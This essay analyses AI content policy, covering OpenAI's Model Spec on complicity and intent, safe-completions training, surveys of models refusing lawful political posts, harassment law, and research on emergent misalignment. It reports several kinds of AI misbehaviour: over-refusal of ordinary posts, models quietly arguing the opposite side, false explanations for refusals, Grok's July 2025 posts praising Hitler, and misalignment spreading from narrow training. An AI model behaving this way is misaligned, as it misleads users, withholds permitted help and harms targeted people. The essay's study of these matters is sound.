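"Complicity", which means knowingly taking part in somebody else's wrongdoing, fits OpenAI's own example better than "endorsement". The company also considered a reply in which the model declines to help with a bomb but gives the volume of a sphere in case that is all the user wants. The reply doesn't express approval of bombing, but OpenAI marked it as a violation because it "denies the intent but helps anyway". The objection seems to be that the model knowingly does part of the work.

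People hold each other to this standard. Suppose a customer tells a hardware shop assistant that he wants rope to strangle his neighbour. Refusing him may prevent nothing, since the shop next door sells the same rope, but most people would think very badly of an assistant who sold it to him. American law sometimes applies a similar standard. For example, a federal statute prohibits teaching bomb-making to someone known to be planning a violent crime.

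Unlike a shop assistant, a language model probably doesn't have a conscience. But the people who run an AI company do, and they decide in advance what their model will do for users who announce a crime. If they chose to let it help, they would be like a shop owner who tells the staff to ignore whatever customers say about the rope.

A company that wants to avoid complicity has a reason not to help with a crime, which is a weaker demand than preventing it. OpenAI's rules are consistent with this, since they forbid the model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by reporting users on its own initiative. The company monitors use itself and may, after human review, tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

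Refusing the bomb-builder may also have practical benefits. Someone who starts by asking about the volume will probably ask about detonators next, and a series of trivial answers could save him time. In the RAND hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues suspected that models helped novices partly by keeping them motivated, and a cheerful assistant might also motivate a bomber. These effects are speculative, though, and OpenAI doesn't mention them in its explanation.

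The best thing about this kind of refusal is that it does so little harm. Apart from novelists and people who are joking, hardly anyone says they are building a bomb unless they are, and the user loses only a calculation they could do themselves. Avoiding complicity is a good enough reason to withhold an answer of almost no value, but it would be a poor reason to withhold valuable information from large numbers of people because some of them might intend harm.

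It also depends on the user's purpose being wrong, and a purpose can be "illicit" without being wrong. A woman whose country forbids her to travel without her husband's permission might ask how to leave without it. Her purpose is illegal, but a model that helps her isn't taking part in any wrongdoing. OpenAI tied its separate rule on obeying local law to a set of human-rights principles, so it may well want the model to help her. But its rule on illicit behaviour makes no exception for unjust laws.

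Complicity can apply to offensive expression too. If a user asks for a bigoted essay and says he hopes it will get his neighbours to attack the family across the road, a model can refuse because of the plan. The company doesn't have to decide whether the essay's opinions are off limits, and the model can still write the same essay for a debating club. A policy that is permissive about opinions can therefore include this kind of refusal without contradicting itself.

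### Shopkeepers and shoplifters

The framing of a request also matters in OpenAI's shoplifting examples. The model refuses a user who wants tips on getting away with shoplifting, but gives a shopkeeper a list of methods to look out for.

OpenAI originally put the refusal to give shoplifting tips under a rule about complying with the law. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that explaining in general terms how to do something illegal is usually protected speech in the United States. He could see why a company might not want to offer such tips, but he didn't think the law was the reason. By October 2025 OpenAI had moved the shoplifting examples to a rule about assuming users' best intentions.

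Unlike the two answers about the bomb, the two about shoplifting would differ in content. OpenAI specifies that the shopkeeper's list should leave out detailed instructions for carrying out each method. The shopkeeper needs to know that thieves hide things in prams, which an experienced thief already knows. Instructions for getting a pram past the door would be more useful to the thief. The list might still help a beginner, but OpenAI considers it impractical to withhold everything that somebody could misuse. That position is easy to accept for shoplifting, since each theft does limited damage and many shopkeepers have a good reason to ask.

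OpenAI doesn't extend this tolerance to more dangerous information. The model must not give a methamphetamine recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations to anyone, including a historian. A good motive doesn't excuse a bad method either. If a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline to help and suggest ways to appeal or find a patient advocate.

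When users ask for dangerous help, the model may refuse a request it would otherwise have answered if they state a bad purpose. A good purpose rarely gets them an answer that the rules would otherwise withhold, so they have little reason to invent a good purpose. But a user with a bad purpose can keep quiet about it, because OpenAI tells the model to assume the best when intent is unclear. Context counts for more with gore and erotica, which the model may write for artistic or scientific purposes.

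### Whether to rely on what users say

The strongest argument for considering stated intent is that it is evidence. Suppose that one in a million people who ask how a certain lock works is planning a burglary, but one in ten of those who say they want to get into a neighbour's flat. An answer to someone who has said so is 100,000 times as likely to go to a burglar. This matters because a good explanation of the lock may improve a burglar's chances. But it can't explain the refusal to calculate the bomb's volume, because the answer wouldn't improve a bomber's chances, however likely the user is to be one.

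Intent also matters when the user is the one in danger. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that he has lost his job, can't pay the rent and wants to know where to buy a rope. He could find a hardware shop on any map, but OpenAI wants the model to respond to the possibility of suicide. A rule based only on whether the answer contained dangerous information would not account for that possibility.

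A company also has a legal reason to consider what users say they intend. In the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended. That defence would be much harder to make if a user had announced his plan and the model had kept helping.

Judging intention is unreliable because people can lie. OpenAI forbids its model from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it must not ask the person who wants to know the bomb's volume whether he plans to build it. This is sensible, because a bomber would deny it and honest users would resent being asked.

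Some harms also depend on how people use a text after the model has written it. OpenAI gives this as the reason the Model Spec doesn't specifically cover some kinds of spamming and scamming, though the company's usage policies prohibit both.

Guessing intent from wording is even less reliable. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests, each asking for the electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance and the probability of a misfire. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem, including a list of components, but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

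Yuan and colleagues call the second request "slightly more explicitly malicious", but it is only blunter, with no stated harmful aim. The model had in effect favored the user for sounding like an engineer, which an actual bomb-maker may do better than a curious teenager.

### Text the user already has

OpenAI's exception for transforming text the user supplies depends very little on the user's intent. For example, the model may turn a directory of former students into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, although it would not look up those numbers for the user.

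OpenAI considers the added risk minimal, because the user already has the text and many other tools can translate, format or spell-check it. This uplift reasoning partly answers the worry about an attacker who has a protocol in a foreign language, since the attacker could use an ordinary translation program. It is less convincing for summaries, which OpenAI allows but doesn't list among the tasks that simpler tools can do.

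The limits of the exception follow the same logic:

- The model may use only material from the user's own input, and may not refine dangerous details.
- It may not fill in missing parts of disallowed content.
- It may not clarify or correct instructions for something harmful or illegal.
- It may not look up disallowed content from a title or link that the user supplies.

These limits exclude the kinds of help, such as error correction, that would add most to what the user already has. A rule that allowed the model to fix both the grammar and the chemistry would be very dangerous. In practice, fixing the language can be hard to separate from fixing the chemistry. If an instruction is ambiguous, a fluent translator has to choose a meaning, and the right choice might also correct the chemistry.

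The exception covers only what OpenAI classes as restricted or sensitive content, so it doesn't override the separate rule on hate. A teacher who wants a Nazi leaflet translated has to rely on that rule's own allowance for critical and educational uses. This is a little odd, because the teacher already has the leaflet, and if having the text is a good enough reason to translate a dangerous document, it should be an even better reason to translate an offensive one.

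### Training a model to judge its own answer

OpenAI trained o3 to choose between full compliance and refusal. It trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, in which the model tries to be as helpful as it can without giving an answer that breaks the rules. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages in this method.

In the first stage, researchers collect examples of good behaviour. Every prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, with written rules about what an answer may contain. The researchers add those rules to the prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult them before answering. Another model removes unsafe answers. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them. It learns to answer harmless questions fully, to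 give general guidance when only the details are dangerous, and to decline with an explanation and alternatives when it can't help safely.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and gets higher rewards for better ones. Each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

*r = h × s*

Here is how that might work for a student's question about a dangerous virus, with invented scores.

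| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete laboratory protocol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with some borderline details | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

An answer with a severe violation scores zero, however useful it is, and a bare refusal scores very low. The model can raise its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or, when that would be unsafe, by offering relevant alternatives. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. An answer with a small violation can outscore one with none if its extra detail is helpful enough. Whether this happens depends on how heavily the scoring model penalizes small violations.

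OpenAI changed the rules as well as the training. Under its old policy on wrongdoing, the test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. The test is now whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", based on factors such as step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting. This is close to a test of uplift. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of commonly known methods used by car thieves. But intent still counts. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", the model should politely refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

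Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with another model grading most of the results. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

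Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which its answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled columns show a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. They are better evidence about the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 is also more capable in many other ways.

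The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because much of it may come from better-written refusals. Those are worth having, but they make little difference to someone who wants to build a bomb. The grading model scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the safe-completions version improved by more than a point in the controlled comparison. On that scale, a bare refusal always got a 1, while a refusal with some safety advice could get a 2 and one with useful alternatives could get a 3.

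The evidence on severity is more important. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But the researchers graded each answer separately, so the results don't show whether a patient user could put together something dangerous from a series of acceptable answers.

Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that follow its policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the model refuses the same requests as before but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

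Training a model to always offer something can produce strange results. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. The approved reply declines to explain how to make explosives but offers to discuss how engineers in safe fields, such as robotics, think about "remote activation of a spherical device". That is more relevant to a bomber than the volume of a sphere, which OpenAI would withhold from a user who says he is building a bomb. The reply would have been better if it had ended after the refusal.

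Good examples matter because a model and its graders must use them to work out what a general rule means. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The bomb-volume examples do address a difficult case, whether or not one agrees with OpenAI's verdict.

### Checking who the user is

Safe-completions also disadvantage honest experts. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it withheld the numbers, recommended fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank. That is a reasonable reply to a stranger, but o3 would have been more useful to a licensed technician preparing a fireworks display.

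A company can help the technician if it can verify who he is. Anthropic has verification programmes for people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI offers what it calls trusted access. In these programmes, the company checks an applicant and then relaxes some safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a particularly restrictive version of this approach.

An identity check changes who gets an answer, but not how much the answer adds to that person's abilities. Suppose that one in 1,000 anonymous users who ask for working attack code is a criminal, compared with one in 50,000 verified users. An answer given to a verified user is then 50 times less likely to go to a criminal. Unlike a stated purpose, a verified identity is hard to invent during a conversation, and the company can hold the user responsible for misuse.

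But identity is only a clue to intent. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, who would surely have passed a credential check. Criminals can also steal or buy a verified account. A company therefore needs to keep monitoring the people it has approved, and its model can still be complicit in what they do. If a verified security tester says he is about to attack a hospital that hasn't hired him, the model should refuse to help.

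Checks of this kind tend to leave out people whose work is legitimate but hard to document. An employee of a large security firm can point to an employer and a contract, but a teenager who finds software flaws as a hobby, a retired chemist or a researcher between jobs may have neither. People from countries where the company doesn't operate may be unable to apply, and a journalist investigating a government may have good reason not to hand over a passport. All of them have to rely on the ordinary model, so it's important that it isn't needlessly strict.

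Verified access is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, the ban on information hazards was a root rule, and OpenAI ruled out any "good cause" exception. Read literally, the rule leaves OpenAI no way to unlock a detailed protocol for a vetted virologist without a separate model or an exception that the Spec doesn't describe. That strictness may be wise for biological weapons, because even a few dangerous people among the approved users could do enormous harm. It makes less sense for computer security, since defenders often need the same working code as attackers and can use it to fix the flaw before attackers exploit it.

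## Offensive opinions: what models will write

A company has no reason to check a user's credentials before its model writes an offensive opinion, because nobody needs a qualification to hold one. The form of the request matters more. Someone interested in the view that people of a certain religion make bad citizens could ask a model to:

- explain what people who hold this view believe, and why
- write an essay arguing for it
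- write a social media post promoting it, ready to publish
- state the view as the model's own opinion

Few people object to an explanation. A teacher, a moderator or a member of that religion may need one, and the reader can see that the model is reporting somebody else's view. An essay might convince the user, but as Scanlon would point out, he asked for a one-sided case and can judge it. A post is meant for people who didn't ask for it, including the people it insults, so it is much closer to the sign in Waldron's example. If the model offers the view as its own, the user is no longer the author, and the company has built a product that may tell millions of people their neighbours make bad citizens.

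The harm doesn't always grow in that order. A post that spreads widely may do more damage than an opinion a model gives one person in private. But the company is most responsible for the opinion, because no user chose what it would be.

### Arguments and Facebook posts

Between August 26 and September 10, 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models the same 64 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects. In 24 prompts, they asked what arguments people make for a position, which is closer to asking for an explanation than for an essay. In the other 40, they asked for a Facebook post promoting a position. The table shows how many requests each model accepted, along with the February 2024 results for the three companies included in both tests.

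| Model | Arguments (24) | Facebook posts (40) | All 64 | Company's 2024 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
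| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 supplied every set of arguments, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 17 of the posts and GPT-5 refused 13. Anthropic's 2024 model had refused every post. *That Violates My Policies*, a summary of the findings by The Future of Free Speech, suggests that models are more cautious about posts than arguments because posts are more "actionable" and may reach a wider public.

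That would be a good reason to hesitate over a post attacking a religious group, but it is a poor reason to refuse most of the posts in this test. They covered questions such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments, whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and whether Europe's colonial past is to blame for poverty today. People publish posts on both sides of these questions every day. The results therefore show much more about how models handle political controversy than about how they handle open bigotry.

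Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues chose the prompts by consensus, wrote them in English and submitted each one once, with no follow-up. A model can answer the same prompt differently the second time, so the four-post difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be chance. The researchers also counted a post as accepted even if it included counterarguments, though a user who wanted plain advocacy might not have. They used the models' programming interfaces, but a check of 12 prompts per model in the ordinary chat windows found no significant difference.

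Models occasionally refuse even to repeat a text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek refused to repeat passages about social issues at rates between 1.2% and 3.9%.

### Posts that argue the other side

A model can also accept a request and then write the opposite of what the user wanted. Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2025), who contributed a chapter to the same report, measured how often this happens. They took 50 headlines from American news sites and had AI models turn them into 264 yes-or-no opinion questions. For each question, they asked four models for a "yes" answer, a "no" answer, a post arguing "yes" and a post arguing "no".

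No model refused a request. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. For example, when asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, GPT-4o wrote that silencing educators undermines "the very essence of academic freedom".

The Future of Free Speech's press release *New Report* (2025) says that "some models" reversed such posts 22% of the time, but it doesn't name the models or give the number of posts. The figure applies to two of the four models and one of the four kinds of request, and amounts to about 58 of 264 posts for each of those models. Across all 1,056 outputs, GPT-4o took the wrong side about 11% of the time and DeepSeek about 12%. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely did so, even in the "no" posts (6% and 3%).

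GPT-4o also classified which side each output took, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Its mistakes probably don't explain most of the 22%, because it found so few reversals by Grok and Gemini. It is less clear whether the reversals amount to censorship. Hardly anybody holds some of the positions, such as that event organisers shouldn't prioritise safety, and a model might have misread such a strange instruction. But when DeepSeek was asked to accuse China of destabilising the Middle East, it wrote that China "adheres strictly to international laws and norms", which is harder to explain as confusion.

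Greene and Shapiro worry that users may not notice a reversal. That is a risk when a program posts automatically, but someone who reads a two-sentence post before publishing it will surely notice. A slanted answer is harder to spot than a reversed one. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes models that never refused but heavily steered their political answers, so a company could score perfectly on a refusal test and still restrict what users can say.

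### Newer models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about the five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), compared with 14% for the other five. They refused flyers more often than limericks.

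The board also asked for the models' own opinions, such as whether the user should support a government, and insisted on a yes or no. The models declined 41% of the time, the highest refusal rate for any of the nonviolent requests but also the easiest to defend. The board counted a balanced answer as a refusal if it gave no clear verdict, and a model that explains both sides and leaves the decision to the user doesn't deprive him of anything.

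The models were strictest about violence. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify violence against an authority or to depict or endorse it in a limerick. Neither an argument nor a limerick would help anyone carry out an attack, and philosophers have debated for centuries when it is right to kill a tyrant. But many of the board's prompts named living people, and a company has good reason not to supply arguments for killing them.

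Models often gave false explanations for their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising Turkey's president, once claiming that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers criticising President Trump.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) similarly found that models refused requests for help mobilising people more often than requests that only expressed a view, even when the activity was lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government. These refusals were also easy to get around. Chinese models complied with the overwhelming majority of the requests they had at first refused in English once the requests were reworded.

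SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech, has tested newer models than those in the 2025 test. Grok 4.20 completed 98% of the requests when it reasoned before answering, but only 63% when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 51%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 29%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 2025 test because SpeechMap uses different prompts. They also depend on which model judges the answers. When SpeechMap switched its judge from GPT-4o to a Grok model, Sonnet 4.6's score fell six points for the same answers.

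Models have not simply become more permissive, and they still differ greatly between companies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme subjects, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed nearly every time.

### Reasons to refuse that don't depend on uplift

Anyone can write a bigoted post, so a company that refuses to write one can't claim to be withholding a dangerous ability. It could give several other reasons for refusing.

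The most serious concern is the dignity of the people the post attacks. Waldron's argument about assurance gives a company a reason to be careful with anything a user is likely to publish. Free-speech advocates reply that the person who publishes the post should answer for it. Mchangama makes this case in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*. He contrasts "User Empowerment", which treats AI as a tool and punishes those who misuse it, with "Preemptive Safetyism", which blocks speech before anyone has written it. His approach works well for fraud and harassment, which are already illegal. It offers less to the father in Waldron's example, because putting up the sign is legal in the United States.

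A company may also have its model refuse offensive requests because it doesn't want to be seen as the speaker. This is a strong reason to stop a model from presenting bigotry as its own opinion, but a weak reason to refuse an essay a user has plainly asked for. People don't usually think a debating coach believes every speech he helps write.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that companies adopt broad rules on hate partly to protect their reputations and avoid trouble with regulators. Advertisers and public opinion add to the pressure. Few advertisers want to appear next to a racist joke, and in a survey of 33 countries that Mchangama describes, fewer than half the people in each country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Mchangama replies that democracies have to protect speech that majorities dislike. He is right about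 governments, but a business may reasonably give its customers what they want, as long as it admits to doing so.

Commercial pressure can also favour permissiveness. After SpeechMap reported that xAI's Grok 4 Fast had completed only about 78% of its requests, someone from xAI asked for a retest. xAI had changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation), and according to SpeechMap the two versions of the model then scored 94% and 98%.

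A company can't satisfy every group that rates its models. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism, published an index based on more than 25,000 chats with six companies' models (ADL, 2026). According to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, the ADL ran its tests between August and October 2025, so they overlapped with the Future of Free Speech test. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that a model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why.

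| Company | Prompts accepted (Future of Free Speech) | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 21 |
| Meta | 95% | 31 |
| Google | 91% | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 80% | 50 |
| OpenAI | 80% | 57 |
| Anthropic | 73% | 80 |

The more requests a company's model accepted in one test, the worse it scored in the other. This is partly because each test rewards what the other penalises. But a model could write an offensive argument on request and still rebut it when a user sincerely asks whether it is true. An index that scored these two behaviours separately would be more useful to a company that wants its model to be permissive without spreading falsehoods.

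Foreign law is the reason for refusing that can do the most damage to free expression. For much of 2024, Google restricted what Gemini would say about Narendra Modi after the Indian government accused the company of breaking the law. A company that wants to do business in India may have little choice about what it shows users there. But Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand, citing Thai law, even though the Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States. The board couldn't tell whether anyone had intended this. It noted that social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country that forbids it, and recommended that AI companies tell users which law or government request led to a refusal.

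### Grok's posts in July 2025

These reasons matter more because permissiveness has drawbacks. On July 8, 2025, Grok's automated account on the social network X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

xAI apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the software that fed instructions to the account, not the underlying language model. The company said that for 16 hours the change had restored old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the instructions, which it said had led Grok to copy users' extremist views.

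This explanation is plausible, since changing the system prompt also moved Grok 4 Fast's SpeechMap score by up to 20 points. Greene and Shapiro mention an earlier case, in which Grok began arguing unprompted that there was a "white genocide" in South Africa after somebody changed its system prompt. But the explanation also suits xAI, because it blames the instructions rather than the model. The same instructions might not have made another company's model praise Hitler, and outsiders had no way to test that.

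After the episode, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content because the account had also insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. But the commercial damage seems to have been limited. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

Grok published these posts under its own name, to an audience that included the people it was attacking, and in many cases nobody had asked it to praise Hitler. The posts combined the last two requests on the list, the public post and the model's own opinion. A company could forbid such posts and still let its model write a user's essay, so Grok's posts don't show what happens when a company lets users request offensive text.

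### Whether training on offensive text spreads

However, to make a model more permissive, a company may have to train it on offensive text, and that training could have unintended effects on how the model behaves elsewhere.

The worry comes from research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Researchers first saw this in models trained to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the finding by training GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and then asking it unrelated questions. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about cars included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

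To find out why, they compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into simpler patterns called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The procedure had three main steps:

1. Out of 2.1 million features, pick 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training.
2. Strengthen each of these in the original model and see whether it starts to misbehave.
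3. Weaken the most promising ones in the badly trained models and see whether they behave better.

Ten features stood out, and the researchers called the strongest the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the models trained on bad advice behave better. That training seems to have taught the models to play a nasty character when answering every other question too.

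Despite the name of that feature, Wang and colleagues trained their models on wrong advice and faulty code rather than offensive text. A small 2025 experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, came closer to testing offensive text. Its pseudonymous author, megasilverfist, had an AI model add swear words to about 2,000 factual answers on encyclopedia topics while keeping the facts, then trained a small version of Meta's Llama on the result.

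The new model did more than swear. When offered a wish, for example, it demanded help tracking down a woman who had left. But most of the answers that an automatic judge rated as harmful were merely rude. The author read the 75 with the worst ratings and found 10 that were clearly malicious, compared with none from a model trained on the clean versions. The judge marked answers down for swearing even when told to ignore it. The author concluded that the model had taken on the character of someone who swears a lot, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

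This is one person's reading of one small model, which the training had also made less coherent. Other experiments suggest that training data doesn't have to be offensive to cause emergent misalignment. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports the effect after training on crude but harmless answers, and cites a study in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough. These kinds of training may all teach the model to behave unlike a normal assistant.

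The resulting characters aren't all the same. megasilverfist, in *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, compared the internal changes in several such models and found more than one cluster. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests for eight kinds of misbehaviour, found that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. A company that relied on a single misalignment score could therefore fail to tell whether a model had become vulgar or dangerous.

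What a model learns from offensive training data matters for a usage policy. In the profanity experiment, every user asked a neutral question and every answer was profane, so the model learned profanity as its normal way of talking. A model trained to write a bigoted speech when a novelist asks for one learns something different, because the request explains the speech. It may learn to express a character's views without adopting them.

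Two results support this distinction. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models still usually refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved across many unrelated subjects. The compliant models did as asked but didn't misbehave as broadly. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

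Neither experiment is a direct test, because neither trained a model to write offensive opinions only when asked. Some evidence also points the other way. megasilverfist found that ordinary models showed some misalignment when told to swear, without any new training, so asking for a style can also bring out some of the character associated with it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers, those without safety training became more severely misaligned than those with it, so removing a model's refusals may make it easier to corrupt later.

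A company can reduce the risk by making sure that offensive text in its training data always follows a request for it, and by testing the finished model on neutral questions. If the model has developed a bad character, the damage may take little training to repair. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

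## Harassment of particular people

A bigoted essay is usually about a group, and its author hopes to convince somebody. A harasser instead uses words to frighten or exhaust his target, often until she leaves a job, a school or the internet. Scanlon's defence of expression relies on readers weighing the reasons they are given, and a harasser gives his target no reasons to weigh.

### One joke, five requests

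Suppose a user wants jokes about big ears. He might ask a model to:

1. roast him about his own ears
2. insult a coworker's ears, for his private amusement
3. write fresh taunts to send to a girl whose classmates already bully her about her ears
4. turn the taunts into fifty messages, to send her from fifty accounts
5. find her home address

The jokes in the first four answers could be nearly identical, so a classifier that looked only at their wording would struggle to tell them apart.

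A user who asks to be roasted has consented to the insults. If the user asks for an insult about a coworker, the coworker hasn't consented, but she will hear it only if the user repeats it, and people have always been rude about their colleagues in private. A company that is permissive about offensive expression should allow both requests.

Suppose a user asks a model for taunts about a girl's ears and says he means to hurt her. The taunts would go to someone who doesn't want them. The harm is worse because she is a child, but the model should refuse even if she were an adult. Complicity is a better reason for refusing than operational uplift, because the user has said he means to hurt a particular person. Operational uplift is a poor reason because he could easily think of taunts without help.

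The fourth request moves from expression to operational help. None of the fifty insults is worse than the joke about the coworker, but because each is in a different voice, the user can pose as fifty people. The girl will think that fifty people despise her, and when she blocks one account, forty-nine will remain. A model can write all the insults in seconds, whereas a bully working alone at three minutes each would need two and a half hours, and most bullies would get bored long before the end.

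A target's home address matters because it lets somebody turn up at her door, even though the address is neither rude nor an opinion. Bostrom would call it a data hazard.

### Speech to a person and speech about a person

The difference between the coworker and the girl resembles Volokh's (2013) distinction, in *One-to-One Speech vs. One-to-Many Speech, Criminal Harassment Laws, and “Cyberstalking”*, between speech to an unwilling person and speech about a person to the public. American courts have mostly upheld laws against harassing phone calls, which restrict speech to a person. Volokh thinks the courts are right, because someone who doesn't want to hear a message is unlikely to learn anything from it, and the caller can still talk to everyone else. A public post about someone may upset them just as much, but banning it would also keep it from other people who may want to read it. He would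 let the law punish such posts only under established exceptions to free speech protection, chiefly threats and perhaps libel.

He had reason to worry about broader laws. In 2011, police in New Jersey charged a council candidate with harassment over a flyer that used a photograph of his opponent in a hot tub to mock him. The case failed some months later. That same summer, federal prosecutors in Maryland charged a man who had posted about 8,000 tweets over several months, many of them insulting a Buddhist leader. A judge dismissed the case.

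Weinstein (2021), in *The Federal Cyberstalking Statute, Content Discrimination and the First Amendment*, disagrees that the Constitution generally protects online harassment addressed to the public. He points out that harassment campaigns have cost people their jobs, led to suicides, and often driven women offline. His examples include the attack on Kathy Sierra, a successful blogger on software design.

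Volokh's position is convincing for a single critic with a blog, but less so for 8,000 tweets. Readers learn little after the first hundred, but the woman the tweets describe may feel she has to keep checking them. The man also seems to have tagged her, so they appeared in her notifications. Volokh acknowledged that they might therefore count as speech to her, though the prosecutors didn't argue this.

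A company can use the distinction between speech to a person and speech about her without settling the constitutional dispute. Users usually say which they want, such as a text message to an ex-wife or a review of her restaurant. A model can therefore often identify the intended audience more reliably than it can judge how nasty the words are.

### When a message becomes a threat

American law does not protect threats, whether sent privately or posted. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court decided what a speaker must know before a state can punish him for a threat. Howe describes the facts in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. Billy Counterman sent Facebook messages for years to Coles Whalen, a singer in Denver, and created new accounts when she blocked him. In some messages he referred to having seen her in person, and in some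 he suggested that she should die. Whalen cancelled performances, started carrying a gun and eventually left the state.

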